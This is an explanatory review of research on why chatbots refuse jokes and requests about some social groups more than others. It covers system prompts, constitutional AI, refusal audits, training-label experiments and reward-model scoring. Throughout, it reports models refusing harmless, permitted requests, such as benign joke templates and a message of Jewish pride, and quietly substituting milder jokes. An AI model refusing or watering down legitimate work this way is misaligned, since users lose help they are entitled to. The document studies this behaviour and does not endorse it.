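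Claude's system prompts have mentioned majority groups since at least 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*, a prompt from that year described Claude as not engaging in stereotyping, "including the negative stereotyping of majority groups". The current wording calls for caution instead of a flat ban, though it no longer singles out negative stereotypes.

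The same written rule covers jokes that rely on stereotypes of White people and jokes that rely on stereotypes of Asian people. Claude could be much warier of one than the other and still comply. The rule doesn't mention power, so it gives no special permission to mock more powerful groups. It may mention majority groups because earlier models treated stereotypes about them too lightly, but Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

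Being wary is also different from refusing. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should decline only when helping would create a concrete risk of serious harm, not because a request is "merely edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable". Together, the two instructions suggest that Claude should usually write an edgy joke about a group but try not to base it on a stereotype. A model might do that by writing a milder joke without saying so, which Kim and colleagues would count as a refusal.

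The instruction about stereotypes leaves many jokes uncovered. Kim and colleagues' orange-juice request, for example, is for a joke about stupidity, which isn't a familiar stereotype of either White or Asian people, so the instruction would hardly apply whichever group the joke was about. Any remaining asymmetry between the groups would have to come from something else.

Another rule in the Opus 5 prompt is that Claude avoids writing creative content about real, named public figures. This conflicts with the idea of punching up, which would make presidents and billionaires fair game because they are powerful. The rule protects them anyway, presumably for reasons unrelated to vulnerability, such as the risk of false quotations. For politicians and parties, the same prompt requires Claude to treat every side with the same willingness to answer, the same effort and the same tone.

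Anthropic states that these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies and many researchers use to access the models. A researcher who tests Claude through the API therefore tests it without the sentence on majority groups, unless they add it themselves. The public text is also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison says he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention. Its reply described further blocks of instructions, and Willison concluded that important parts remain unpublished.

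### AI models in place of raters

Written rules can steer a model after training, through a system prompt, or replace human labels during training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people still chose the more helpful of two answers, but a language model chose the more harmless one by comparing both against a short written principle. Training then continued much as in ordinary RLHF.

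Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the January 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Explanations leave more to the model's judgment than a rule that names men or White people would. It is hard to say how far such methods have replaced crowd labels, because developers rarely disclose what share of their safety labels comes from people.

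An AI judge given a written rule may not label texts as people would under the same rule. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this on four hate speech datasets, including Vidgen's, with its exclusion of men, White people and heterosexuals. They asked a range of AI models to classify the same texts with and without the dataset's definition. Supplying the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. It significantly improved agreement with the human labels in 29% of the comparisons and significantly reduced it in another 29%.

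Agreement with the human labels depended heavily on the dataset. The researchers measured it with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hate and non-hate and equals 1 when the model matches every label. With the definitions supplied, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98 on HateCheck, 0.90 on Vidgen's dataset and 0.78 on HateXplain, but only 0.68 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The first two datasets contain texts that people wrote for them, while the other two contain real social media posts. A low score could mean that either the model or the human raters misapplied the definition, and Paschalides and colleagues caution that matching the labels doesn't prove a model followed the rule.

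These scores show that a developer who replaces crowd raters with an AI judge can get quite different labels, even with the same definition. The scores combine all target groups, so they don't reveal whether the models respected the exclusion of White people and men.

As AI judges supply more of the preference labels, their bias comes to matter more than that of the human raters. In the first worked example, human raters prefer a refusal in 80% of comparisons for group A and 55% for group B, a difference of 25 percentage points. If they supply only a fifth of the labels and an AI judge that treats the groups alike supplies the rest, the difference in the combined labels shrinks to 5 points. If the judge instead favours refusal for group A by 30 points, the combined difference is 29 points, and removing the human labels would raise it only to 30.

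For a model trained mostly on AI labels, the few employees who write the principles have the most direct influence. If they write that dominant groups deserve less protection, the difference in which jokes the model refuses is company policy. If they write nothing about dominance, the AI judge has to decide how to treat these groups, just as raters do under an open-ended guideline. The employees' role weakens the hypothesis that today's chatbots refuse some jokes and not others because crowd workers hold certain views about power. That hypothesis is most plausible for models trained mainly on crowd labels with loose instructions, such as those trained on Anthropic's early public data.

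The judge fills that gap with what it learned from pretraining and its own preference training. If the developer trained the judge on human preference labels, views that raters expressed years ago could still influence which jokes a new chatbot refuses, even if no rater has compared the chatbot's answers.

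## Audits of what models refuse to say about different groups

Researchers also test finished chatbots directly, because labels and written rules don't show what a chatbot will do. In an audit of refusals, they send a model many requests that are identical except for the groups involved and compare how often it refuses. This can help test whether refusals depend on a group's power, the expected harm of a joke, or a learned link between certain names and refusal.

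### Swapping who tells the joke and who is mocked

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of jokes. They wrote 80 request templates, half benign and half malicious. One benign template is a request for a lighthearted joke about a group's funny habits for a TikTok sketch, and one malicious template is a request for a joke attacking a group for being lazy. They filled the templates with 33 identities from ten categories, such as race, religion and wealth, and always took the speaker and the target of each joke from the same category. This gave 44 pairs of different identities, and they tested each identity in a pair as both speaker and target. They also tested speakers joking about their own group and requests that named no speaker.

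The five models were Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (both 2025), and Grok 4 (July 2025). GPT-4o also classified each answer as a refusal or not. A human checked 1,540 of these classifications and agreed with 97%.

RR(A→B) is the share of requests a model refuses when a member of group A jokes about group B. The main measure, the asymmetric refusal rate, is the gap between this share and the share refused when the groups swap roles, |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|.

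The table gives the largest such gap for any pair in each category, in percentage points. Each row names the direction of the pair that models refused more often.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy about poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied about physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
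| White about Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight about gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| American about Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Thin about fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Software engineer about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Male about female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist about Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
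| Teenager about senior citizen | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

Claude's gap of 67.5 points means it refused 54 more requests out of 80 when a wealthy person mocked a poor one than when the roles were reversed. These are the most extreme pairs. Averaged over the five models, the gap exceeded 20 points for 18 of the 44 pairs. It was 3.5 points between Christians and atheists and 0.5 between blind and deaf people.

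Kim and colleagues interpret the results as showing that models allow jokes that punch up and refuse jokes that punch down, and most rows fit this idea. They find the same pattern in less obvious cases. Averaged over the four models other than Grok, the refusal rate was 71% when an American joked about a Chinese person and 41% when a Chinese person joked about an American. The rates were 47% for lawyers joking about janitors and 20% for the reverse, and 73% for Christians joking about Muslims and 60% for the reverse. The American result suggests that the refusals reflect power relations within the United States, where Chinese people are a minority. Power relations between the two countries, as rival states, would give less reason for such a large difference.

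Differences in power explain two rows poorly. Teenagers have less money and authority than older people, so a rule that allows punching up would let them joke about senior citizens. All five models instead leaned toward protecting senior citizens more than teenagers, though for GPT-4o and Grok the gap could be chance. Perceived vulnerability explains this better, because people tend to think of old people as frail. The other row is atheists, who are not obviously a dominant group in the United States, yet the models treated them much as they treated Christians.

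### How much depends on the target alone

To separate the speaker's part in the gap from the target's, Kim and colleagues define a second measure, the speaker effect, which compares a request with the same request without a named speaker:

SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

A positive speaker effect means that naming the speaker makes the model refuse more often. Combining the two definitions splits the gap into two parts:

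RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) = [RR(B) − RR(A)] + [SE(A→B) − SE(B→A)]

The first bracket is the difference between the targets when no speaker is named, and the second is what the speakers add. For wealth, most of Claude's gap comes from the first bracket. No model had a statistically significant speaker effect when wealthy people joked about poor people, or the reverse. With 80 requests per condition, any effect larger than about 15 points would have been significant, so the two speaker effects together can account for at most about 30 of Claude's 67.5 points. Claude must therefore have refused jokes about poor people at least about 37 points more often than jokes about wealthy people when no speaker was named.

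The figures for GPT-4o on race imply that it refused 84% of requests for jokes about Black people when no speaker was named, 94% when the speaker was White and 49% when the speaker was Black. It refused 50% of requests for a Black person's joke about White people. Of the 80 requests for a White person's joke about a Black person, 40 were malicious and 40 were benign. A 94% refusal rate means that GPT-4o refused 75 of the 80, so at least 35 of the requests it refused were benign.

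That is hard to explain by the harm in the jokes, since the benign templates asked for harmless ones. A learned association fits better, though it must include the speaker's role as well as the group's name. Some of the responses counted as refusals may have been substitute jokes.

Joking about one's own group lowered refusals for all 33 identities in every model except Grok. The drop was 45 percentage points for GPT-4o when the speaker and target were both fat, and 42.5 points for DeepSeek when both were White. DeepSeek must therefore have refused at least 42.5% of requests for jokes about White people when no speaker was named. The difference between groups is often between frequent and very frequent refusal.

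Speaker effects across groups are much less certain. Claude refused more often when the request named a Muslim or a Hindu as the person joking about Christians, by 15 points in each case. A rule that permits punching up would lead to fewer refusals here, while worry about religious conflict would fit the result. But Kim and colleagues made 440 such comparisons across the five models, and only about three dozen were significant. Chance alone would produce about 22, so no single result of this kind is strong evidence.

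### Why Grok's gaps are small

Grok's gap was 10 points or less for nine of the ten pairs in the table. Kim and colleagues included Grok because they regard it as less censored than the other models. They hoped it would help show whether the asymmetry comes from training data or from safety training.

A model can have small gaps in refusal rates because it treats groups alike or because it hardly refuses anything. Suppose swapping the roles always multiplies the odds of a refusal by four. If the model refuses half of the requests in one direction, it refuses 80% in the other, a gap of 30 points. If it refuses only 1% in one direction, the same bias leads it to refuse about 4% in the other, a gap of 3 points, or about two requests out of 80.

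The published significance levels suggest that Grok was close to this second case. Its 10-point gap on disability was significant at the 1% level. With 80 requests in each direction, a gap of that size can reach that level only if Grok refused almost none of the requests or almost all of them, and refusing almost all is implausible because half were benign. The highest counts that fit are about nine refusals in one direction and one in the other. Grok's low refusal rate could therefore explain most of its small gaps.

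The results for race support this reading. Grok refused at least a quarter of the requests for a White person's joke about a Black person, which was often enough for a gap to appear, and the gap was 25 points.

Claude's smaller gap on race, 16.3 points, has the opposite cause. By the same reasoning from significance levels, Claude must have refused at least 78 of the 80 requests in which a White person joked about a Black person, and at least 65 of the 80 in which a Black person joked about a White person, so its refusal rate had almost no room to rise. Ranking the models by their gaps would make Claude look the fairest on race, although it probably refused the most.

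*VISTA* (2026) reports how often six older vision models refused to answer questions about pictures of people. Qwen2-VL refused for 51% of the pictures of Asian people and 35% of those of Black people. Four of the other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, which was too rare to break the refusals down by type.

The size of the gap still matters more to a user than the odds, because someone who asks Grok for a joke will usually get one whichever group it is about. The odds are more useful for finding out what a model has learned about groups, and so are tests in which it judges jokes instead of writing them.

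### Judging the speaker's intent

Kim and colleagues next gave the models jokes with fixed wording, varied who told them to whom, and asked whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. Of these jokes, 400 mentioned no social group, but the models still judged the same words differently depending on who said them. They called the intent malicious 46% of the time when an able-bodied person spoke to a disabled person, and 21% of the time when the roles were reversed. The rate was 52% when a wealthy person spoke to a poor person and 31% in reverse, and 39% when a White person spoke to a Black person and 26% in reverse.

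The researchers summarise these differences by scoring malicious as +1, uncertain as 0 and benign as −1, then subtracting the average score in one direction from the average in the other. The result can range from −2 to 2. Averaged over all pairs, Grok scored 0.125 on jokes that mentioned no group, in the middle of the five models, and 0.368 on jokes that disparaged a third group, the second highest. When the speaker and listener were White and Black, Grok's score on jokes about a third group was 0.796, the highest of the five. Since models seldom chose "uncertain", this means Grok judged the joke malicious roughly 40 percentage points more often when the speaker was White.

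Grok showed the usual asymmetry when it judged intent, though its refusals rarely did. This is consistent with Grok having learned much the same associations as other models but seldom acting on them by refusing. However, the two tests used different versions. Grok 4 answered the joke requests, while Grok 4 Fast, which doesn't reason before answering, judged intent. The change of model may explain some of the contrast.

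When a White person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, models called it malicious 73% of the time, compared with 44% when a Black person told it to a White person. Kim and colleagues treat the Chinese target as irrelevant to the pair and conclude that models react to identity cues instead of content. That conclusion needs caution for jokes about third groups, because swapping the speaker and listener also changes who is mocking Chinese people. A judge who objects to White people mocking minorities would give the same answers without any confusion about the content.

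In a smaller follow-up, GPT-4o and Claude judged speakers with two identities, such as poor and male. Both judged a wealthy woman's joke to a poor man more harshly than a poor man's joke to a wealthy woman, although only Claude's difference was significant. Wealth mattered more than sex, as one would expect if the models were estimating power.

### Predicting how the listener will react

In the third test, each model played the listener and replied to the joke. GPT-4o then scored how well the listener had taken the joke, from 1 to 5, and how far the reply showed awareness that it might offend. Because the conversations were imagined, these scores come closer to measuring the reaction a model expects from each kind of person than to measuring social harm, which is what Kim and colleagues say they rate.

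Models simulated marginalised listeners as less accepting of jokes than privileged ones. Across all replies, acceptance averaged 3.07 when a privileged person spoke to a marginalised one and 3.65 when the roles were reversed. The gaps were wider when the prompt specified ten traits for each person instead of one. When the prompt stated no relationship between the two people, Grok 4 Fast averaged 2.3 for marginalised listeners and 4.4 for privileged ones. Human raters who scored a sample of the replies also found lower acceptance among marginalised listeners, but the gap was smaller than in GPT-4o's scores.

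The researchers also varied the relationship between the two people. The models predicted the best response to jokes between friends. Most predicted a colder response when a subordinate joked to a boss than when a boss joked to a subordinate, although the boss's joke should have had the worst response if the models followed power alone. Their prediction is probably realistic, since it is risky to tease someone who can fire you. The models' predictions of hurt or annoyance therefore don't always match their ranking of groups.

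### Taoists, and men and women

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) filled 800 templates for openly harmful requests with the names of 41 groups and sent them to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Only some of the templates asked for jokes. Others asked for an insulting dialogue or an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs. The requests named a target but no speaker, so differences in refusals between groups can't come from the speaker's identity.

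Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French had the lowest. Models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people. Among religious groups, they refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Refusal rates for Christians and atheists were also among the lowest.

The power explanation has trouble accounting for Taoists. They are a small minority, and not a dominant one, in the English-speaking countries where most of the training text comes from. A model that protected groups because they lack power should protect Taoists, but one that had learned from examples of abuse would not, because English speakers rarely abuse them. Similarly, the hate speech classifier that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained raised far fewer false alarms for posts about Buddhists than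 for posts about bisexual people.

Expected harm could also explain the Taoist result, because an insult that draws on no familiar stereotype or history of violence may do less damage. Researchers could separate harm from association by testing a group that has suffered terribly but seldom appears in English-language abuse, such as the Yazidis of northern Iraq. If models refused to mock Yazidis as often as they refused to mock Jews, they would be drawing on information about the group's history. Association would be the better explanation if they treated Yazidis like Taoists.

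Khorramrouz and Levy also tested requests about combined identities, such as "Mexican transgender men". The refusal rate typically fell between the rates for the two groups separately, whereas models that added up disadvantages should refuse the combination more often than either group alone. When the researchers combined a protected group with an unprotected one, models usually refused about as often as for the protected group alone. Naming one strongly protected group seems to be enough to prompt a refusal, which looks more like an association than a calculation of power or harm.

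In this audit, refusal rates were low for both men and women, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference between any of the gender groups. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o refused men's jokes about women 25 points more often than women's jokes about men. Based on the published speaker effects, naming the speaker could account for up to 16 of those 25 points, and the remaining 9 could be chance.

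The type of request may matter too. Khorramrouz and Levy used only templates for harmful requests, and 86% of a sample of 500 answers were refusals. When a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rates can't differ much between groups. Kim and colleagues included benign requests, where the response depends on whether the model treats a joke about women as acceptable at all. They also counted it as a refusal when a model swapped in a different joke, whereas Khorramrouz and Levy looked for answers that explicitly declined.

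Refusals can differ in form even when their rate is the same across groups. In the audit of harmful requests, refusals for men were longer on average than those for other gender groups. When GPT-4o refused White people's jokes about Black people, 63% of the refusals were flat, compared with 25% for Black people's jokes about White people, where nearly half of the refusals came with a substitute joke.

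### Harmless requests that mention a group

The clearest evidence for learned associations comes from refusals of harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, from Llama 2 (2023) to models released in early 2025, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% across all groups. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a message whose writer expressed love for Jewish people and pride in being Jewish.

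Neither power nor expected harm is a reason to reject that message, but a model trained to refuse many prompts containing the word "Jewish" might well reject it. Llama 3.1 still answered about five in six of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, so the name makes refusal more likely but is not enough on its own to cause it.

Comparing groups in this way has a trap that Al Hasan and Biswas tried to avoid. Suppose a model refuses 20% of toxic prompts and 2% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic, it refuses 12.8% of all the prompts about A. If 40% of those about group B are toxic, it refuses 9.2% of the prompts about B. The model looks biased, but only the mix of prompts differs. The researchers corrected for this by calculating the refusal rate each group would have if its prompts had the same mix as the whole dataset:

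adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × toxic share of all prompts) + (refusal rate on its harmless prompts × harmless share of all prompts)

In the example, both adjusted rates are 11% if half of all the prompts are toxic. In the real data, the correction changed most refusal rates by less than one percentage point, so the uneven mix caused little error. But the correction only accounts for the share of prompts that are toxic. The toxic prompts about one group may still be nastier than those about another, and the harmless ones may be closer to the borderline. The other two audits avoided this problem by inserting different groups into the same template.

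*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence for association, based on the identity of the person asking. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, refused more often when a profile stated the user's identity than when dialect merely implied it. The comparison covered 706 prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary prompts. If the model were reasoning about who the user was, a clear dialect should have had a similar effect to a label, so the result suggests that explicit identity words account for much of the effect of identity on refusals.

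### Disability, and jokes that name no group

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures give little support for their further conclusion that models protect disabled people poorly. That conclusion also seems to contradict the large disability gaps in joke requests. One model, Airavata 7B, produced harmful content for 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, well above its rate for any other group. In most of the other models, disabled people fared no worse than average. For DeepSeek-R1 7B, the rate for mental disability was 0.05%, the lowest of the 13 groups. The measure of harmful content is also somewhat unreliable, because two AI judges agreed closely on which answers were refusals but much less on which were harmful.

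Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni had ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E produce pictures of everyday activities, then asked for each picture to be made "funnier". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the funnier pictures showed more people who were old, heavy or visually impaired, often as caricatures, but fewer women and members of racial minorities. The researchers published the study in 2025, so the image model they tested is at least two generations old.

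Saumure told PsyPost that companies may have corrected the biases that attract political attention and neglected the others. Under this account, public controversy about a group protects it, rather than the group's power or vulnerability. This would also explain the result for Taoists. But the drop in minorities is hard to interpret as protection. Fewer than 10% of the original pictures showed women, so there were few to remove, and leaving people out of pictures may not benefit them.

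Four of the five chatbots tested by Kim and colleagues refused thin people's requests for jokes about fat people far more often than fat people's requests for jokes about thin people. The image system, however, used fat people as a joke even though the requests named no group. Safety training teaches a model to recognise risky requests, and "make it funnier" isn't one. The researchers who studied the images traced the bias mainly to the image generator, which may also have had weaker training against stereotypes than the chatbot.

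Text models do something similar. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) asked six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families to write punchlines for 10,000 joke set-ups that contained no stereotypes. A classifier labelled about 55% of the finished jokes as stereotypical, and 59% when the models imitated famous comedians. The set-ups came from jokes whose original punchlines were stereotypical, which would push the rate up. But the models added the stereotypes themselves, and such jokes tended to score higher on an automatic measure of humour.

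A refusal audit would miss all of this because it measures how a model responds when the user names a group. A model that refuses a request to mock fat people can still mock them when asked for a joke that doesn't specify a target. This pattern is easier to explain if protection depends on words in the request than if the model consistently protects certain groups.

### Signs from newer models

Two audits from autumn 2026 cover newer models or related decisions, though neither is about jokes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested several models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and a Gemini model, on political questions from users with different invented biographies. Models declined the same question more often when the biography suggested the user was conservative. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users 22% of the time, more often than users of any other race.

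This resembles a positive speaker effect for a dominant group and suggests that such effects persist, but the pattern does not hold across all models. Llama 4 Scout also refused White users most, at 11.9%, but Indigenous users were close behind at 11.2%. The older Llama 3.1 8B refused White users less often than nearly every other group. The direction can therefore change between generations of one company's models, so results from 2024 are a poor guide to what a current chatbot does. With political questions, unlike jokes, the user's identity may also hint at how they will use the answer.

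*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) examines scores for credit, hiring and rental applications, not refusals. Models rated White men without degrees lowest and Black women with degrees highest, about 3 to 4 points apart on a 100-point scale. The race and sex effects run in the same direction as most of the joke results, but the degree effect doesn't, because models favoured people with more education. That is unsurprising, since degrees are relevant to hiring and credit, but it means a simple preference for lower-status people can't explain the ratings. Earlier studies cited in the paper found the opposite racial effect in some tasks, including lower scores for Black men's CVs, so a group can do well in one kind of decision and badly in another.

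### What an audit can say about causes

Khorramrouz and Levy say they did not investigate where the differences came from, and they could not have found out with their method. Auditors see only requests and answers, so they can't tell whether pretraining text, human labels, AI labels or a written rule produced a refusal.

An audit can occasionally rule out a possible cause. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same one-line system prompt, so Anthropic's published instruction about majority groups can't have directly caused Claude's answers.

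Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns were fairly similar within a family of models and varied more between families. Llama 3 8B refused 17% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of statements about social groups, compared with 3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size. The researchers attribute this to training after pretraining. That is plausible, but such training includes human labels, AI labels and examples written for the purpose, and the two models also had different pretraining text.

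The Grok comparison suggests something similar. If a model that seldom refuses still judges White speakers more harshly, the judgment may come from pretraining, while later training determines whether the model acts on it. In that case, raters might have taught chatbots to refuse without teaching them which groups to protect. But Grok also went through training after pretraining, and its developer may have used labels or AI-written answers that reflected the same views, which nobody outside the company can check.

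American participants in the studies by Womick and colleagues saw marginalised groups as more vulnerable than powerful ones, and the chatbots' refusals were consistent with that view. Raters passing on their views could explain the similarity, but so could the pretraining text, which was also written by people with those views. To separate these explanations, researchers have to train models on labels they control and see whether the refusals change.

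## Experiments that change the training labels

In the most direct experiment of this kind, Chehbouni and colleagues trained the same language models on different portions of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and compared what the resulting models refused. Only the company that makes a commercial chatbot can run this experiment on it.

The researchers chose three old models, GPT-2 Large (2019), OPT 2.7B (2022) and Pythia 2.8B (2023), because newer ones have often already had safety training, which would make it hard to tell which refusals came from the dataset. They made three versions of each model. One learned only from the helpful part of the dataset (about 118,000 comparisons), another from the full dataset (about 161,000), and the filtered version from the full dataset minus every comparison whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "older". The filter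 removed about 6,700 comparisons, or 4%. All versions first learned to imitate the winning answers and then went through DPO.

The researchers tested the models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to terminate a contract. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

| Model and training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
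|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2, filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia, helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia, full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia, filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT, helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT, full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT, filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data took all three models from almost no refusals to many. This is good evidence that this kind of data causes refusals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the harmlessness data also contains different prompts and different answers for the models to imitate. To test the labels alone, the researchers would have had to keep the text the same and change only which answer was labeled as preferred.

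A second test used 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about discrimination, with each of the 50 identity terms inserted into every prompt. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of the same prompts with the word "young" and 20% with "older". Each percentage is based on 625 answers to only 25 different prompts. Since only the identity term varied, this is a large asymmetry between groups. GPT-2 trained without the harmlessness data almost never refused anything.

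### Word association or judgments about power

These results fit a learned association with words better than a judgment about power or harm, since neither power nor harm is a reason to refuse a safe prompt. If perceived vulnerability drove the refusals, the rate for "older" should also be higher. Its low rate is easier to explain by where the word appears in the dataset. "Old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part, which is full of conversations about cooking, history and holidays, where "old" may not describe a person.

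DPO could create such an association without any rater favouring a group. Suppose a prompt insults Muslims, and the model gives one answer that joins in and another that dodges the question. Almost any rater will pick the dodge, whatever they think about power. Training then makes dodging more likely after similar prompts. If the data contain few ordinary questions about Muslims for which raters preferred a real answer, the model could learn to dodge questions that mention Muslims even when they contain no insult.

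The filtered models were meant to test this explanation, and their results only partly support it. GPT-2 refused almost a third fewer safe XSTest prompts, and it refused fewer safe prompts for nearly all the identity terms. OPT's refusals fell less, and Pythia's rose slightly.

GPT-2's odds of refusing fell by about 40% for both safe and unsafe prompts, so the filter seems to have made it less likely to refuse in general. If the filter had removed only a link between group names and refusal, refusals of unsafe prompts that name no group should have stayed about the same. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model with a random 4% of the data removed, so it is unclear how much of the change came from removing identity terms rather than from training on less data or from chance differences between training runs.

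Even if the models learned only an association, the raters' views could have helped create it. The raters wrote the prompts as well as the labels. When Anthropic asked them to provoke a harmful answer, some asked racist questions, including why all Black people are drug dealers. Another asked why Germans are so racist. A person who wants to shock will probably choose a group most people think it wrong to insult. Common beliefs about who may be mocked can therefore shape the data before anyone compares two answers. Recruiting a more varied group to label the answers wouldn't remove this influence, because the prompts would be the same.

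The measure of refusal was crude because software searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model is confused. When asked how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films, GPT-2 replied that it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. The models probably learned to apologize from the winning answers, many of which didn't address the question. The 92% for African Americans may therefore include many answers in which GPT-2 said it didn't understand instead of declining. That would still be unequal treatment, but it differs from a chatbot's polite refusal to write a joke.

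A current chatbot should be less likely than GPT-2 to react to a name alone, though the much more capable Llama 3.1 8B still showed signs of doing so with harmless prompts about Jewish people.

### How reward models score group names

Researchers can examine what reward models have learned from the labels before a chatbot learns from those models. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared ten reward models' scores with 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 visitors to EloEverything, a website that asks which of two things from Wikipedia ranks higher. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd of more than 7,300 items. The reward models ranked "Black people" 6,591st on average when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

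The visitors chose to take part and may not represent people in general, but such a large difference needs an explanation. "Human sexual activity" also ranked much higher for the visitors (45th) than for the models (5,913th). A general aversion to sensitive topics would lower both scores, but a belief about which groups have power wouldn't lower the score for sex.

The researchers also searched for short strings of text that one Gemma-based reward model scored especially low. "Jews" appeared in such strings as an answer both to what the greatest thing ever is and to what the worst thing is. A model that had learned contempt for Jews should score the word high as the worst thing, while one that had learned to protect them should score it low as the worst thing but not as the greatest. Low scores for both suggest that the model penalises the word itself. The evidence is weak because it comes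 from one model and the strings also contained fragments of computer code, which tend to score low whatever the question.

These scores don't establish a group asymmetry either. Establishing one would require comparing "Black people" with "White people", or "Jews" with "Christians", in the same models, and allowing for how common the words are. After the researchers accounted for whether words were positive or negative, more common words still scored significantly higher as the greatest thing in five of the ten models. A rare group name could therefore score below a common one even if no rater had ever judged either group.

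Reward models can also respond to who is speaking. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman" in front of otherwise identical answers and checked which version a reward model scored higher. They trained one model, based on Llama 2 7B, on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, using readers' upvotes as preference labels. An unbiased model should score each version higher half the time.

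| Versions of the same answer | Share of comparisons the first version won |
|---|---|
| "I am a woman" against "I am a man" | 90% |
| "I am black" against "I am white" | 79% |
| "I am hispanic" against "I am white" | 73% |
| "I am white" against no statement | 91% |

The preference sometimes outweighed the quality of the advice. Normally, the model agreed with the forum's readers on 79% of comparisons. Putting "I am white" before the better answer and "I am black" before the worse one reduced agreement by 10 percentage points. Swapping the statements raised it to 7 points above normal.

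This resembles the results for jokes, where chatbots often treated speakers from marginalised groups more leniently. But readers of a legal forum weren't judging harm, and the personal statements are an odd way to begin legal advice. The last row shows that the model preferred answers with almost any personal statement to answers without one. Kumar and colleagues also varied the speaker's identity, not the target of a joke.

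Elle prompted reward models to favour a particular group's preferences and concluded that this was not enough to correct the models' poor match with some groups' opinions.

### Labels against pretraining

Kumar and colleagues found the bias in all seven language models that they turned into reward models, and suggest that it therefore comes from the preference data. But the models could also have picked up similar biases from the large collections of text they learned from before seeing any preferences. The comparison between models gives only the average size of the bias, so it doesn't show whether every model favoured the same groups. The researchers reduced the bias by adding altered examples to the training data. This is useful to developers, but it doesn't show where the bias began, because later training can also weaken a bias from pretraining.

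Christian and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences better by training Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical labels and checking their scores every 1,000 steps. The Llama-based models leaned towards words like "freedom" and the Gemma-based models towards words like "love". This difference was already present in the original models before they learned to follow instructions.

With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. When the researchers varied the amount of data, they found that it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely overcome the difference. Even that wasn't enough when they compared Llama or Gemma with Qwen, a third model family. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method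 was designed to preserve more of the original model.

These amounts are much larger than the number of comparisons likely to concern any one group. In the full Helpful and Harmless dataset, only about 6,700 prompts contain any of the 50 identity terms. If group names behave like words such as "freedom" and "love", the labels on those prompts would be unlikely to override what a model learned in pretraining. The researchers didn't test group names, so this is a conjecture. But a few thousand labels that consistently favour refusal might have more effect than a larger number that don't directly concern the relevant words.

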